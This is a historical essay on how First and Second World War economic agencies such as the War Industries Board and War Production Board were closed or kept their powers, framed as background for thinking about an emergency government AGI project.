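# How Second World War economic agencies were closed or kept, and what that suggests about an emergency AGI agency

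## Wartime economic agencies and what it means for one to end

During the Second World War, the governments of the United States, Britain and Japan set up agencies that divided scarce materials among factories, fixed prices, rationed food, directed scientific research and built plants. Many of these were emergency agencies, created for a crisis and understood from the start to be temporary. They held more power over private business than governments usually have in peacetime, which raises the question of whether such agencies give up that power when the emergency ends. People who plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, ask this because some of them propose that a single government project should build it, with comparable emergency powers. If such a project would keep its powers afterwards, that is a reason not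 to found it, or to found it on different terms.

### Why a war economy needs direction

In peacetime, prices mostly determine which factory gets the steel. In economic mobilization, the government directs materials, factories, labour and prices to serve a war, so officials make many of these decisions instead. Governments do this partly because war production must be large and partly because it must grow quickly. For 1942 alone, President Franklin Roosevelt asked American industry for 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks and 8 million tons of shipping. When the country entered the war, only about 15 percent of its industrial production was for military purposes, according to a history of the war administration hosted by ibiblio.

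A government could try to get all this by paying more than anyone else, but it would drive up prices for everybody, itself included, and its own purchasing offices would bid against one another. This had already happened in the United States in the First World War, when five procurement agencies inside the War Department often competed for the same materials and factories. According to the encyclopedia entry *War Industries Board (WIB)*, this led to shortages that seriously slowed the war programme in the winter of 1917–1918.

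Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons of plate in the next three months. A factory that builds landing craft wants 80 tons and one that builds farm tractors wants 60, so they can't both get all they want. If the government doesn't intervene, the steel goes to the highest bidder. That may well be the landing-craft factory, since the Treasury backs it, but then the navy pays more for every craft, and the tractor maker passes its own higher costs on to farmers.

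A priority is a legal ranking that obliges suppliers to fill some orders before others. If the landing-craft order has one, the mill ships 80 tons to the yard and the remaining 20 to the tractor maker. But if a tank plant then places an equally ranked order for 50 tons, the top-ranked orders total 130 tons, and the ranking doesn't show how to divide the mill's 100 tons between them.

An allocation is a government decision on how much of a scarce material each user may have. An official who thinks the army will go hungry without tractors might give the yard 65 tons of steel and the tractor maker 35. The method is attractive because the shares add up to what the mill can produce. But the official needs to know the mill's output and how badly each factory needs steel, and both factories have a reason to exaggerate their need.

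Price control means legal ceilings on what sellers may charge. If the ceiling on steel is $50 a ton, neither factory can outbid the other, and the navy's costs stay down. But the two factories still want 140 tons between them, so the mill has to choose whom to supply. It might favor its oldest customer or whoever ordered first. Because the ceiling doesn't determine who gets the steel, a government that controls prices in a shortage has a strong reason to allocate goods as well. Rationing applies the same idea to households by limiting how much sugar or petrol each person may buy.

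Allocating every product in a national economy would have been hopeless, so American officials allocated three widely used metals instead. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) describes this system, the Controlled Materials Plan. A committee estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium would be available in the next quarter and divided it among 13 "claimant agencies", including the War Department and the Maritime Commission. Most of the claimants allotted their shares to their main contractors, who passed portions on to subcontractors. The committee allotted more than it expected the mills to produce, because some allotments always went unused as they were passed down. In 1944 the military agencies received about 55 percent of the carbon steel. The office that represented civilian consumers received less than 1.5 percent, though farming, housing and the railways had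 their own claimants.

### The agencies

The main bodies appear below in order of founding. The War Industries Board dates from the First World War and was the precedent American planners had for the Second. The dates for the three later American agencies come from HyperWar's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government*, a list of the wartime bodies and the orders behind them.

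| Body | Founded | Task | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board (United States) | July 1917 | Coordinate industry's part in the war; arrange prices for raw materials | Began under the advisory Council of National Defense; separate from 1918 under the Overman Act |
| Ministry of Supply (Britain) | August 1939 | Equip the army; control raw materials | Ministry of Supply Act 1939 |
| Ministry of Food (Britain) | September 1939 | Buy, price and ration food | Ministers of the Crown (Emergency Appointments) Act 1939 |
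| Office of Price Administration (United States) | April 1941, under a longer name | Set maximum prices and rents; ration consumer goods | Executive order, then the Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 |
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (United States) | June 1941 | Organize and fund research on weapons and military medicine | Executive Order 8807 |
| War Production Board (United States) | January 1942 | Direct war production; divide scarce materials | Executive Order 9024 |
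| Ministry of Munitions (Japan) | November 1943 | Direct production of aircraft and other munitions; allocate materials | Imperial ordinance |

These bodies differed greatly in strength. The War Industries Board supervised Allied purchasing in the United States, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, but it started out weak because its parent council could only give advice. It gained real authority only in March 1918, when President Woodrow Wilson strengthened it and made the financier Bernard Baruch its chairman. Wilson also used a law that let him reorganize departments to separate the Board from the council, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopaedia of the First World War.

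The War Production Board was strong from its first day. Its members only advised, and all its authority sat with the chairman, Donald Nelson, whose decisions were final under the president's order. The order also allowed Nelson to take over military purchasing, but he left that with the army and navy because he thought a takeover in 1942 would slow production. The Board reported that in 1944 it seized materials or property only seven times, while other agencies did so 46 times with its approval. The Board was describing its own restraint, so its account warrants some caution, but it does show that an agency's powers on paper can be a poor guide to what it does day to day.

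The Office of Scientific Research and Development worked differently. In *Executive Order 8807*, Roosevelt (1941) told its director to use existing laboratories where available and let him sign contracts with universities, companies and other institutions. The Office's committee members served without pay. People regularly employed elsewhere therefore did much of the research, in buildings the Office did not own.

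### Orders, statutes and expiry dates

An executive order is an instruction that an American president issues under authority he already has from the Constitution or earlier laws. He can create an agency with one order and close it with another. Roosevelt created the research office this way. He tied it to the national emergency he had declared a month earlier but gave it no end date. Most of the new civilian war agencies were part of the Office for Emergency Management, which the wartime government manual reproduced in ibiblio's *Emergency War Agencies* describes as a framework within the president's executive office.

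A statute needs a vote in Congress, and Congress can attach a sunset clause, which ends a law or body on a set date unless someone renews it. The Office of Price Administration began under an executive order and moved onto a statute in January 1942. The agency's annotated text of the law, *Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 and Stabilization Act of 1942* (1944), gives the original expiry date as 30 June 1943. In October 1942 Congress extended the act to 30 June 1944, and on the day it was due to expire, Congress extended it by another year. The president could also end the controls earlier by proclamation, and Congress could do so by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

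The expiry date threatened the agency with closure, and each renewal also gave Congress a chance to change the terms. In 1944 Congress required the price administrator to consider industry's recommendations before issuing a general price regulation, and to lift rent control in any area where he found it had become unnecessary.

The statute also put duties on the administrator that a president's order need not contain. Roosevelt listed several of them. The administrator had to explain each regulation, consult the industry where practicable and report to Congress every quarter, and people harmed by an order could challenge it in a special court. The War Production Board also heard appeals and consulted industry committees, but by its own account it did so largely by choice, so a later chairman could have done less.

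An executive order created the War Production Board, but its main powers came from two laws passed by Congress. Sorting the agencies into those with a statutory basis and those without would therefore be too simple.

Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*, within eleven days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. It allowed the president to move functions from one executive agency to another, including functions that earlier laws had assigned to a particular agency, as long as the change related to the conduct of the war. He could not use this power on the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending. If he concluded that a bureau should be abolished, he had to report that to Congress with his recommendations. The act also let agencies sign war contracts without following the usual contracting laws.

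The act's powers over reorganization and contracts would last for the war and six months after it, unless the president or Congress ended them sooner. The agencies would then return to their old functions except where a new law provided otherwise. The act gave no calendar date and did not define the end of the war, so the powers' expiry depended largely on when someone formally declared the war over. A third part of the act, which had no such time limit, widened the president's control over foreign exchange and foreign-owned property in wartime or in any other national emergency he declared.

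The *Second War Powers Act, 1942*, which became law on 27 March 1942, gave the president the powers in the steel example. He could require a company to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. If defence needs would cause a shortage of materials or facilities, he could allocate them on whatever conditions he thought necessary in the public interest. He could also inspect a company's books and summon witnesses. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. A mill that broke its contract with the tractor maker to comply owed no damages. Most of the act, including these powers, was to expire on 31 December 1944.

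Congress gave the priority and allocation powers to the president and let him use them through any department, agency or officer he chose. In April 1942 he chose the chairman of the War Production Board, who passed parts of the authority to the military purchasing departments. The Board had already handed consumer rationing to the price office in January. Because the president had only delegated these powers to the Board, he could move them elsewhere without asking Congress again.

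### Four things that can end at different times

"The agency ended" can therefore mean several things. The organization can close, so that its name, its head and its place in the government disappear. Its legal powers can lapse, so that nobody may give the orders it used to give. Its staff can leave government or move to another office. Its property, including factories, stockpiles and files, can go to a buyer or to another part of the government. The wartime Congress made much the same distinctions in the First War Powers Act, which separately lists duties and powers, personnel, and records and public property as things the president could transfer.

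From the start, the War Production Board operated under an order with no end date, but its powers over materials came from a law that was due to expire. Many of the government's new war factories belonged to other bodies, such as the Defense Plant Corporation. The distinction between an agency and its powers also affects how to assess the ratchet effect, the claim that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Someone who counts agencies and someone who counts powers can disagree about whether the same government shrank.

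Suppose a country at war runs short of copper. Its parliament passes a Copper Act, which for five years lets the prime minister decide who may buy copper, acting through any office he chooses. He sets up a Copper Office with 400 staff and two smelters. The war ends after three years, and he closes the Copper Office on 1 June.

On the same day he names the Ministry of Trade to carry out the Copper Act. About 250 of the 400 staff move there and take the files with them. The smelters go to the Treasury, which plans to sell them when the price is right. A manufacturer who wants copper on 2 June still needs a permit, and probably gets it from the same clerk. The emergency agency has closed, but the Ministry of Trade is now its successor agency, a body that takes over the functions, staff, records or property of one that has closed. The authority to refuse a permit is a residual power, an emergency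 legal power that remains usable after the emergency or after the agency that first held it has closed. This power expires in two years unless parliament renews it.

These events could just as easily happen in the opposite order. Parliament might repeal the Copper Act on 1 June but forget to close the Copper Office, which would still have 400 staff and two smelters but no authority to refuse anyone copper.

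## The War Industries Board closes, 1918 to 1919

The War Industries Board closed seven weeks after the fighting stopped in November 1918. Of the agencies in this history, it came closest to simply disappearing. Americans planning how to close the Second World War agencies repeatedly referred to it, mostly as a warning. It could close so quickly partly because it had very little legal power to give up.

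### An agency that ran on a letter

The Board's statutory basis was more doubtful than that of any other American war board, according to *Government Control over Prices*, an official history by Garrett, Lubin and Stewart (1920). Its parent council could only advise, and the closest thing the Board had to a charter was Wilson's letter of 4 March 1918, which offered Baruch the chairmanship and listed his duties. Baruch was to open up new sources of supply, convert factories where necessary, decide which orders went first and buy for the Allies. He made the final decision on everything except prices, on which Wilson told him to follow the advice of a separate committee.

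Wilson used the Overman Act to make the Board independent in May 1918, but his order gave it no new authority over industry. Congress had spread the powers to seize materials and compel factories to take orders across several laws and agencies, so the Board depended on other officials to use them.

In practice the Board bargained. In August 1917 it needed copper for the Allies, and the producers wanted 25 cents a pound. The Board proposed a provisional 20 cents, discussed commandeering the metal if they refused, and then raised its offer to 22. The producers agreed to deliver 77 million pounds with the price left open, and in September the government set it at 23.5 cents. Frank Taussig, an economist who helped fix the prices, later wrote that most of these deals were voluntary but that some industries accepted them "virtually under duress". He attributed this to a veiled threat of seizure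 and the certainty that the public would condemn anyone who held out (quoted in Kester, *The War Industries Board, 1917–1918*, 1940). Baruch could also cut off a firm's materials, but according to 1914-1918-online he still had to negotiate with the big steel and motor companies.

In September 1918 the Board stopped nearly all building unconnected with the war, and the Senate demanded to know what authority it had to do so. Baruch cited the president's letter and the shortages.

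The staff were temporary, like the legal arrangements. Baruch left detailed policy to "commodity chiefs", each in charge of one material or product. They were presidents and managers of large firms who served for a dollar a year and had businesses to return to.

### From the armistice to 1 January

After the armistice of 11 November 1918, the army and navy began cancelling contracts and the Board started lifting its limits on civilian use of materials. On 19 November, Baruch wrote to Wilson proposing to close the Board. A December 1918 newspaper report, *Accept Baruch's Resignation from the War Board*, quotes his reasoning. He wrote that with the contracts cancelled there was "no longer a shortage of materials", so the Board had removed its limits at once. The need for maximum prices was disappearing too, except in a few cases that he thought the War Trade Board could handle.

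Wilson replied on 30 November, accepting the resignation and agreeing that the Board's activities should cease on 1 January 1919. But Wilson (1918), in *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*, also approved of handing to "the proper permanent Departments" those activities "with which the Government ought not permanently to dispense". Baruch had likewise written that work of lasting value was moving to permanent departments, so even this closure was partly a transfer. It is hard to say how much survived, because neither man listed the activities in these exchanges, but they clearly did not want to keep the power to ration steel to civilian industry.

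According to *War Industries Board (WIB)*, Wilson directed the Board's dissolution on 31 December 1918, but it was not formally disbanded until mid-1919. Its staff left before the formal disbanding. Baruch used his own money to send home the Board's 4,000 women workers, according to Time's *U.S. At War* (1943).

The Board also avoided the most laborious part of demobilization, settling the army's munitions contracts, which fell to the War Department. Crowell and Wilson (1921), in *Demobilization*, put the commitments to be liquidated at $35 billion. The department slowed production gradually because it feared that a blanket stop order would throw industry into chaos. War businesses came to a standstill in three months on average, and within a year the department had settled most of the manufacturers' claims. Benedict Crowell had been Assistant Secretary of War, so the book's glowing tone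 about the department's work needs discounting. Even so, the settlements were necessary and took far longer than closing the Board.

### Why it closed so fast

Baruch's explanation was that the shortage had ended. The Board's own price index weakly supports this. Its figure for metals fell from 216 in November to 211 in December, which suggests there was no immediate scramble for steel and copper, though some price ceilings may still have been holding prices down. An end to shortages explains why the Board lifted its restrictions, but not why nobody kept the organization to manage reconversion.

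The journalist Peter Edson, in *1918 experience shows need for post-war plans* (1943), blamed a lack of authority. The Board had ample powers for war but none for what came after, and late proposals to extend them got no support in Congress. The politics were also bad. The Republicans had won the House on 5 November, and the historian Frederic Paxson, in *The Great Demobilization* (1939), judged that this made Wilson a lame duck, though Wilson didn't know it. Edson adds that even the outgoing Congress wanted nothing to do with Wilson's proposals.

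The administration made little effort to keep the Board. On 30 November 1918, the Secretary of War, Newton Baker, reported to Wilson on a meeting that Baruch and other agency heads had attended (*Newton D. Baker to Woodrow Wilson*, 1918). He said they were unanimous that the country needed no policy of "reconstruction" and that the government had only to remove its restrictions and let business resume. Baker was not a neutral reporter, since he had opposed creating the Board, but Wilson took much the same view, saying in a passage that Mises Wire quotes that "we took the harness off" after the armistice.

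The staff wanted to leave as well. Edson repeats a joke that 230 of the 231 dollar-a-year men in Washington wanted to go home as soon as possible, and that the Board "caught the midnight train home" on armistice night. Crowell and his co-author write that the War Department's executives also wanted to leave but stayed to wind up the contracts.

The Board's legal weakness seems to me the most important of these explanations, because it determined what would happen if nobody acted. To stay useful in peacetime, the Board would have needed a new law, or at least continued obedience from firms that had complied out of patriotism and fear of seizure, while a letter was enough to close it. Congress was hostile, the chairman wanted to resign and the president saw no further need for controls, so no one was likely to try to preserve it.

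### The Industrial Board of 1919

Some businessmen had liked working together under official protection and had reason to regret the Board's closure. The Sherman Act of 1890 made many agreements between competitors illegal, but the government had applied the antitrust laws more loosely during the war. Once the Board had gone, companies that met to discuss prices risked prosecution again.

In February 1919 the Secretary of Commerce, William Redfield, set up an Industrial Board under George Peek, who had served on the War Industries Board. Buyers were holding back because they expected prices to fall, so Peek planned to negotiate lower prices with each industry and announce them as fair. The steel makers agreed to a price list in March. The government's Railroad Administration, a major buyer of steel, refused to pay those prices, and the Attorney General objected that the agreements broke antitrust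 law. The board's members resigned in May.

An agreement to lower prices is still an agreement on prices, and without a war the government had no good answer to that objection. Himmelberg (1968), in *Business, Antitrust Policy, and the Industrial Board of the Department of Commerce*, doubts that preventing a depression was the real purpose and argues that organized business groups were trying to force the Wilson administration to revise antitrust law. If he is right, at least some of the pressure to continue wartime arrangements came from the companies the government had been directing, and existing law stopped them.

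### The bodies that stayed open

Other war controls took longer to end. On 15 November 1918, four days after the armistice, Wilson set the first maximum price for the steam sizes of anthracite coal. The fuel controls rested on an act of Congress, and Paxson observes that controls based on statute could not be relaxed as quickly as was reasonable. The government had also guaranteed the price of wheat until 1 June 1920. Baker warned Wilson that nobody had set up a system to deal with the 1919 crop, so the end of the war added administrative work.

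The Railroad Administration ran the railways from December 1917 until 1 March 1920. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff puts its deficit at nearly $1.7 billion. Officials could end a limit on steel use by no longer enforcing it, but the trains had to keep running, and the government had to return the lines to their owners on agreed terms. Some people also hoped for permanent public ownership, and Congress faced a demand that the workers manage the railways.

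The War Finance Corporation lasted longest. Congress created it in April 1918 to lend to war industries, and in 1919 allowed it to finance exports. It stopped making new loans in 1920, but Congress revived it over Wilson's veto in January 1921, as farm prices were collapsing. It then lent mainly to help agriculture until the end of 1924, and formally ended in 1939. A lender can find new borrowers when its original purpose ends, and this one's new borrowers had support in Congress.

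### The model returns in 1933

The War Industries Board stayed closed, but its methods came back. During the 1920s industries formed trade associations through which competing firms shared information. In 1931 Gerard Swope of General Electric proposed that such associations coordinate whole industries with government backing. President Herbert Hoover rejected the idea as coercive. *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* (Kirat and Marty, 2020) traces how Franklin Roosevelt then took much the same approach, with agreements that bound every firm in an industry and were protected from antitrust suits.

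Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration opened in 1933 under Hugh Johnson, who had represented the army on the War Industries Board. Other officials of 1918 also returned to Washington, and Rockoff sees Baruch's wartime ideas in the law behind the agency. But the agency needed that new law, and it closed in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck the law down. The survival of people and ideas from 1918 is a much weaker kind of persistence than a residual power.

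The government also kept some legal powers after the Board's offices emptied in 1919. The 1916 act that authorized the Council of National Defense was still in force in 1940, when Roosevelt used it to set up a National Defense Commission. Congress had also left the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 in force, and it helped Roosevelt take control of private gold in 1933.

### Did quick decontrol cause the boom and the slump?

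Prices rose fast after the war and then collapsed. Rockoff's figures cover the years up to 1920. The output column mostly reflects basic materials such as steel, copper and petroleum.

| Year | Price level (1916 = 100) | Industrial output (1916 = 100) | Money stock ($ billion) | Federal spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 100 | 100 | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| 1917 | 120 | 132 | 24.3 | 7.3 |
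| 1918 | 141 | 139 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| 1919 | 160 | 137 | 30.7 | 12.4 |
| 1920 | 185 | 108 | 35.1 | 5.7 |

By this measure, prices rose 17.5 percent in 1918, 13.5 percent in 1919 and 15.6 percent in 1920. If decontrol had set off the inflation, they should have risen faster after the controls ended than in 1918. The money stock grew by about 17 percent and then 14 percent in the two postwar years, which is enough to explain most of the boom without decontrol.

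The wholesale figures in Garrett and colleagues make the controls look more effective. Wholesale prices rose 21 percent in the four months to July 1917, before formal price fixing began, but only 8 percent between September 1917 and the armistice. So keeping ceilings on metals and other materials might have slowed the boom somewhat. But the Board had no authority over food and fuel, which were a large part of what households bought.

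Decontrol explains the slump even less well. Industrial output barely changed in 1919, the first year without the Board, then fell sharply in 1920, when federal spending dropped by more than half. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates that year. Paxson points to the farms, which had expanded to feed Europe and then lost their market because Europe was too poor to buy. Wholesale prices fell by more than a third in 1921, when the Board had already been shut for two years.

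### What the next war's planners took from it

Officials in the Second World War mostly remembered the confusion. In December 1942, when the War Production Board was less than a year old, the Labor Department issued Moore (1942), *Dissolution of War Industries Board and release of its industry controls, 1918*, a 58-page history of how the board's predecessor had ended. Six months later the National Resources Planning Board, a federal planning office, published Samuelson and Hagen (1943), *After the war, 1918-20*, on what demobilization had done to jobs and incomes. The planning office's *National Resources Development Report for 1943* (1943) treated the removal of economic controls as a separate task from discharging soldiers and disposing of war plants. According to a wartime article in the Social Security Board's bulletin, study of 1918 to 1920 had already given valuable guidance on price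 control, the allocation of materials and the cancellation of contracts.

Baruch urged Congress to pass a standing law that would let the president mobilize men, materials and money as soon as a war began, so that the next board wouldn't have to start with only a letter for its authority. By late 1943 he was also planning for the end of the war. Edson describes him heading a new unit in the Office of War Mobilization that took up contract termination first, then surplus materials, then the government's war plants, work that led to the Baruch-Hancock report of 1944. Edson wrote that in 1918 Baruch had been too busy running war production to plan for any of this.

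## The dispute over civilian production, 1943 to 1944

American officials began arguing about how to end economic mobilization more than two years before Japan surrendered. Hardly anyone disputed that most production controls should end once both Germany and Japan had lost, but officials disagreed about factories that ran out of war work before then. When the army cut a contract, the factory's owner might still have machines, metal and a trained workforce, but the War Production Board's "limitation orders" banned or capped the manufacture of many consumer goods, from refrigerators to typewriters. The Board had to decide whether owners could go back to making these goods while the war continued.

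The War Production Board also had a legal reason to consider the question. It acknowledged in its report for 1944 that it had imposed these limits to meet war needs and would have to relax them if they no longer served a military purpose, directly or indirectly, so someone had to judge whether they still did.

### Early planning

In April 1943 Ernest Kanzler prepared a study for the Board on reconversion, the return of factories, materials and workers to civilian production. Some high officials, particularly in the military services, already thought such planning distracted from the war, according to *Postlude to War*, the last part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration. The Board kept planning anyway. It originally meant to cover cancelled contracts and surplus property too, but as other offices took these over, it concentrated on idle plants and spare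 materials.

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) puts the peak of war production in November 1943. On 30 November the Board resolved to permit more civilian goods wherever workers, plants and materials became available, provided more urgent production didn't suffer. In December the government announced that it would close four aluminium production lines, its first cut in war materials. The Board also approved a trial run of two million electric irons that month. Many people meanwhile feared that peace would leave workers and returning soldiers idle for months, which Time called a common nightmare.

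In a February 1944 report, Bernard Baruch and his colleague John Hancock recommended cancelling war contracts as soon as military needs allowed and timing the cancellations to fit a planned growth in civilian output. They wanted the War Production Board to manage that growth, since they thought the agencies that had mobilized the economy were best placed to remove the controls. They also recommended that the Board and the armed services each prepare "X-day" plans listing the production they would cancel and the plants they would release when Germany surrendered, and that companies be able to retool before their war work ended.

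Much of the Baruch-Hancock report was about paying manufacturers for cancelled contracts. A manufacturer with his capital tied up in a cancelled contract couldn't buy materials for anything else, so Baruch and Hancock proposed that the purchasing departments negotiate quick and final settlements. The government's accountants would check the arithmetic and could reopen a settlement only for fraud. The government would also clear its property out of a private plant within 60 days of receiving an inventory. Roosevelt carried out many of the recommendations through three executive orders, and Congress wrote similar settlement rules into the Contract Settlement Act in July 1944.

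The proposal to restart civilian production caused far more trouble than these financial provisions. Most people expected Germany to lose before Japan, and the most common estimate was that war production could then fall by about 35 percent while the fighting in Asia went on. The Board's planners wanted civilian industry to be ready to absorb the workers this would release.

### Nelson's four measures

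In June 1944 Donald Nelson announced a four-part programme. Manufacturers could use aluminium and magnesium, which were now plentiful, in essential products if they had the workers. They could build a working model of any product they planned to sell after the war. They could order machine tools for civilian production, from surplus stock where possible. A company with idle capacity could also apply to make a restricted product under a "spot authorization", which a regional office of the Board would grant plant by plant.

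The Board attached conditions to even the smaller concessions. A company could build no more models than it needed to test a design, could not exhibit them to create demand, and needed approval to spend more than $5,000 on them in a month at any one plant. A company that wanted new machine tools had to let the Board check whether suitable ones were already idle somewhere.

Spot authorization mattered most because it allowed actual production. Suppose a company with 40 workers in a small town used to make lawn mowers and now makes ammunition boxes. In October 1944 the army cuts its order for boxes. The company applies to the Board's local office to make 2,000 mowers early in 1945.

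The application then needs a certificate from the War Manpower Commission, the agency that steered civilian workers towards war jobs. The Commission has to confirm that labour is available and that making mowers won't interfere with recruitment for war plants in the town or elsewhere. If a foundry 200 miles away is looking for men with the same skills, the Commission can refuse.

Once the company has the certificate, its application goes to the local Production Urgency Committee. A Board official chairs the committee, and its other members come from the military and civilian agencies with an interest in the area's factories. If the committee approves, the company can use idle stocks and gets an allotment of steel that ranks behind more urgent orders. If the army wants more boxes in December, the workers are still there to make them. The Board later found that a substantial number of firms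 used the scheme to keep their workers together between military contracts.

### The case for waiting

The services' best evidence was that munitions output fell short of schedule in every month until March 1945. By 1944 the main obstacle was a shortage of labour, since metals and factory space were fairly plentiful. A welder had good reason to leave a landing-craft yard for a refrigerator factory if he thought the new job would outlast the war, and he would be hard to get back. The War Manpower Commission couldn't draft civilian workers or assign them to jobs, so restricting civilian production was one of the few ways the government could keep people in war plants, and the Commission sided with the services.

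They also worried about morale. Workers who read that washing machines were coming back might conclude that the war was nearly won, and soldiers might resent it. Nelson mentioned this concern to a senator in March 1944 when explaining why civilian production had not grown faster. Military needs could also rise suddenly, as they did that winter, and a factory that had converted to washing machines might take weeks to return to making shells. Waiting too long would leave some people out of work for a few months, but moving too early might leave soldiers short of ammunition.

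Nelson's side replied that a missed schedule did not prove a shortage at the front. *Postlude to War* supports this view and reports evidence that supplies were never inadequate. Nelson's staff had also judged the army's supply position satisfactory before he announced the programme. The services then argued that particular programmes were still behind. *Time* listed radar, heavy trucks and bombs among the army's worries and quoted Nelson, who politely called the quarrel "a failure to agree on assumptions".

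The Board also argued that the labour shortages were mostly local. In a July review, it concluded that they need not prevent civilian production in towns or plants where no war work would suffer. Many workers who lost a job in one town could not or would not move to another. Some would stop looking for work and be unavailable if military orders rose again, so it was better to keep them employed making civilian goods such as lawn mowers. A sudden cut-back in May at the Brewster aircraft plant in Long Island City had already shown the danger of unplanned layoffs.

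Gropman judges the army's motives more harshly, writing that it would have been happy to see pools of unemployed workers with nowhere to go but the war industries. If he is right, the unemployment that Nelson wanted to prevent would have helped the army recruit war workers, and better planning could not have reconciled the two sides.

### Byrnes rules, and Nelson and Wilson leave

The army appealed to James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice who ran the Office of War Mobilization, which Roosevelt had created in May 1943 to settle disputes between agencies. Byrnes first postponed the programme while he reviewed it. Nelson was recovering from pneumonia and argued his case to Byrnes by telephone. According to Time, a majority of Nelson's own lieutenants, backed by the army and navy, had shelved his order while he was away.

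Byrnes approved nearly all of it. The Board issued the light-metals orders on 15 July, the rule on models on 22 July and the rule on machine tools on 29 July. Spot authorization was delayed until 15 August, and Byrnes made each application subject to review by the local committee, which would give the labour question heavy weight.

The services then demanded that Roosevelt remove Nelson. Some of Nelson's opponents accused his side of being willing to prolong the war to give certain businesses a head start. Roosevelt asked Nelson to go on a special mission to China, and Nelson agreed. Gropman treats the trip as a way of getting Nelson out of Washington and concludes that the army forced him out.

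Charles E. Wilson, the Board's vice-chairman and a former president of General Electric, resigned a few days later. He complained in a letter to Roosevelt that members of Nelson's personal staff had inspired unfair attacks on him and stories that he opposed partial reconversion, according to *U.S. War Production* (1944), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion. Nelson denied responsibility. The stories had some basis, since *Postlude to War* lists Wilson among the opponents of Nelson's programme, though he may have objected mainly to its timing. Roosevelt had asked Wilson on 19 August to stay until Germany surrendered, but within a week he accepted the resignation and made Julius Krug acting chairman.

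Krug told a Senate committee that he was "in complete accord with" Nelson's plans for gradual reconversion. In early September the Board announced the first approvals under the spot plan. It also said that after Germany's defeat it would remove all controls except those needed to maintain war production.

### The near halt in December

The war in Europe did not end that autumn. Military orders had been falling since the start of the year, but they rose in November and again in December. In November the services asked Krug to suspend spot authorization for three months, and he refused. But on 1 December the Board signed a joint statement with the army, the navy and the War Manpower Commission that gave the services much of what they wanted. For 90 days, areas with tight labour markets would get no new authorizations except in unusual cases.

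The German counterattack in the Ardennes began on 16 December, after this decision, and made any relaxation politically impossible. Krug announced that the Board was now assuming the war would "go on indefinitely". Officials had refused about 16 percent of applications before the joint statement. They refused 38 percent in the two months after it, and the rate rose in every kind of labour market.

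| Labour area | Refused up to 2 December 1944 | Refused 4 December 1944 to 2 February 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (tightest) | 24.7% | 57.6% |
| Group 2 | 18.7% | 41.9% |
| Group 3 | 9.8% | 32.6% |
| Group 4 (least tight) | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Unclassified | 10.4% | 27.0% |

These figures understate the change, because an approved company still needed workers and materials. By early February, officials had approved 4,989 applications covering about $710 million of scheduled production, but *Postlude to War* describes the programme as virtually inoperative in December. The aluminium measure also achieved little. The Board authorized nearly five million aluminium cooking utensils for 1944, but most makers waited months for metal and then received large new war orders.

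The quarrel was out of proportion to the production at stake. The Board authorized about $121 million of spot production for the last quarter of 1944, and companies made only a fraction of it. American munitions output that year was $61.3 billion, or roughly $15 billion a quarter, so even the full authorized amount would have equaled less than 1 percent of munitions output. The Board found that the work relied mainly on part-time workers, idle time in war plants and people already making civilian goods. It was judging its own scheme, but a scheme this small is unlikely to have drawn many workers away from war production. The services could still argue that the announcements themselves had done harm by encouraging workers to leave, and the Board's figures don't show whether they did.

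The War Manpower Commission wanted to limit how many workers less essential businesses could employ, but had no statutory authority to enforce this. On 23 December Byrnes had the Board threaten to withdraw priorities and allocations from businesses that refused to comply. Officials were now using the power over materials to control labour as well, though in August they had been discussing how to give it up.

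### Did large companies want the delay?

Bernstein (1967), in *The debate on industrial reconversion*, thought the resistance served less patriotic ends, which he described in his subtitle as "the protection of oligopoly and military control of the economy". An oligopoly is a market that a few large sellers dominate.

According to Bernstein, large war contractors had a competitive reason to support the army's delay of civilian production, and executives from such companies held many of the senior posts at the Board. Suppose three companies made most of the country's vacuum cleaners before the war, and in August 1944 one loses its military contracts while the other two are still busy with theirs. If that company can restart at once, it may have the market to itself for a year, and a newcomer might gain the same advantage. The two busy companies would therefore prefer that nobody start until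 everyone can.

A fair amount of evidence supports this. Gropman agrees that some business leaders opposed reconversion because they were tied to war work and feared that competitors would get ahead. Most of the companies that wanted to start early were small, and 72 percent of spot applications came from establishments with fewer than 50 workers. Nelson had also rejected the idea of holding plants back until their whole industry could convert. He called it "fair and convenient" but physically impossible, and said the country needed to keep a competitive economy.

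But big business did not act as a bloc. Gropman finds large companies on both sides, and Bernstein (1965) himself reported that businessmen were undecided and divided over ending the controls, in *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946*. A company's interest depended on when it expected to lose its war contracts. The backgrounds of the two main antagonists don't clarify the dispute much either. Wilson's old company made household appliances and might have gained from delay, while Nelson came from the retailer Sears, which needed appliances to sell.

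Krug's conduct is also a problem for Bernstein's account. If the services and their business allies had removed Nelson to kill the programme, they would presumably have wanted a successor who would drop it. Krug kept it, published more detailed plans and refused the November request for a suspension. Defenders of Bernstein can reply that keeping a programme on paper is easy and that hardly anything got made. Even so, approvals fell most sharply after military orders had risen, and the services' stated reasons explain that timing without any reference to market shares.

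The historian Paul Koistinen sees the reconversion dispute as one episode in a longer struggle over who would hold power in the American economy. He describes a "conservative mobilization alliance" between industry and the military that began to form in 1940, in passages from *Arsenal of World War II* (2004) that *The Political Economy of American Warfare, Part Four* (2013) reproduces. He thinks Byrnes protected this alliance and generally helped the services delay reconversion, though Gropman complains that Koistinen does not document Byrnes's protective role. Hawley (2006), summarizing the book in a review, writes that the alliance thwarted reformers in 1944 and 1945 and obstructed them after the war.

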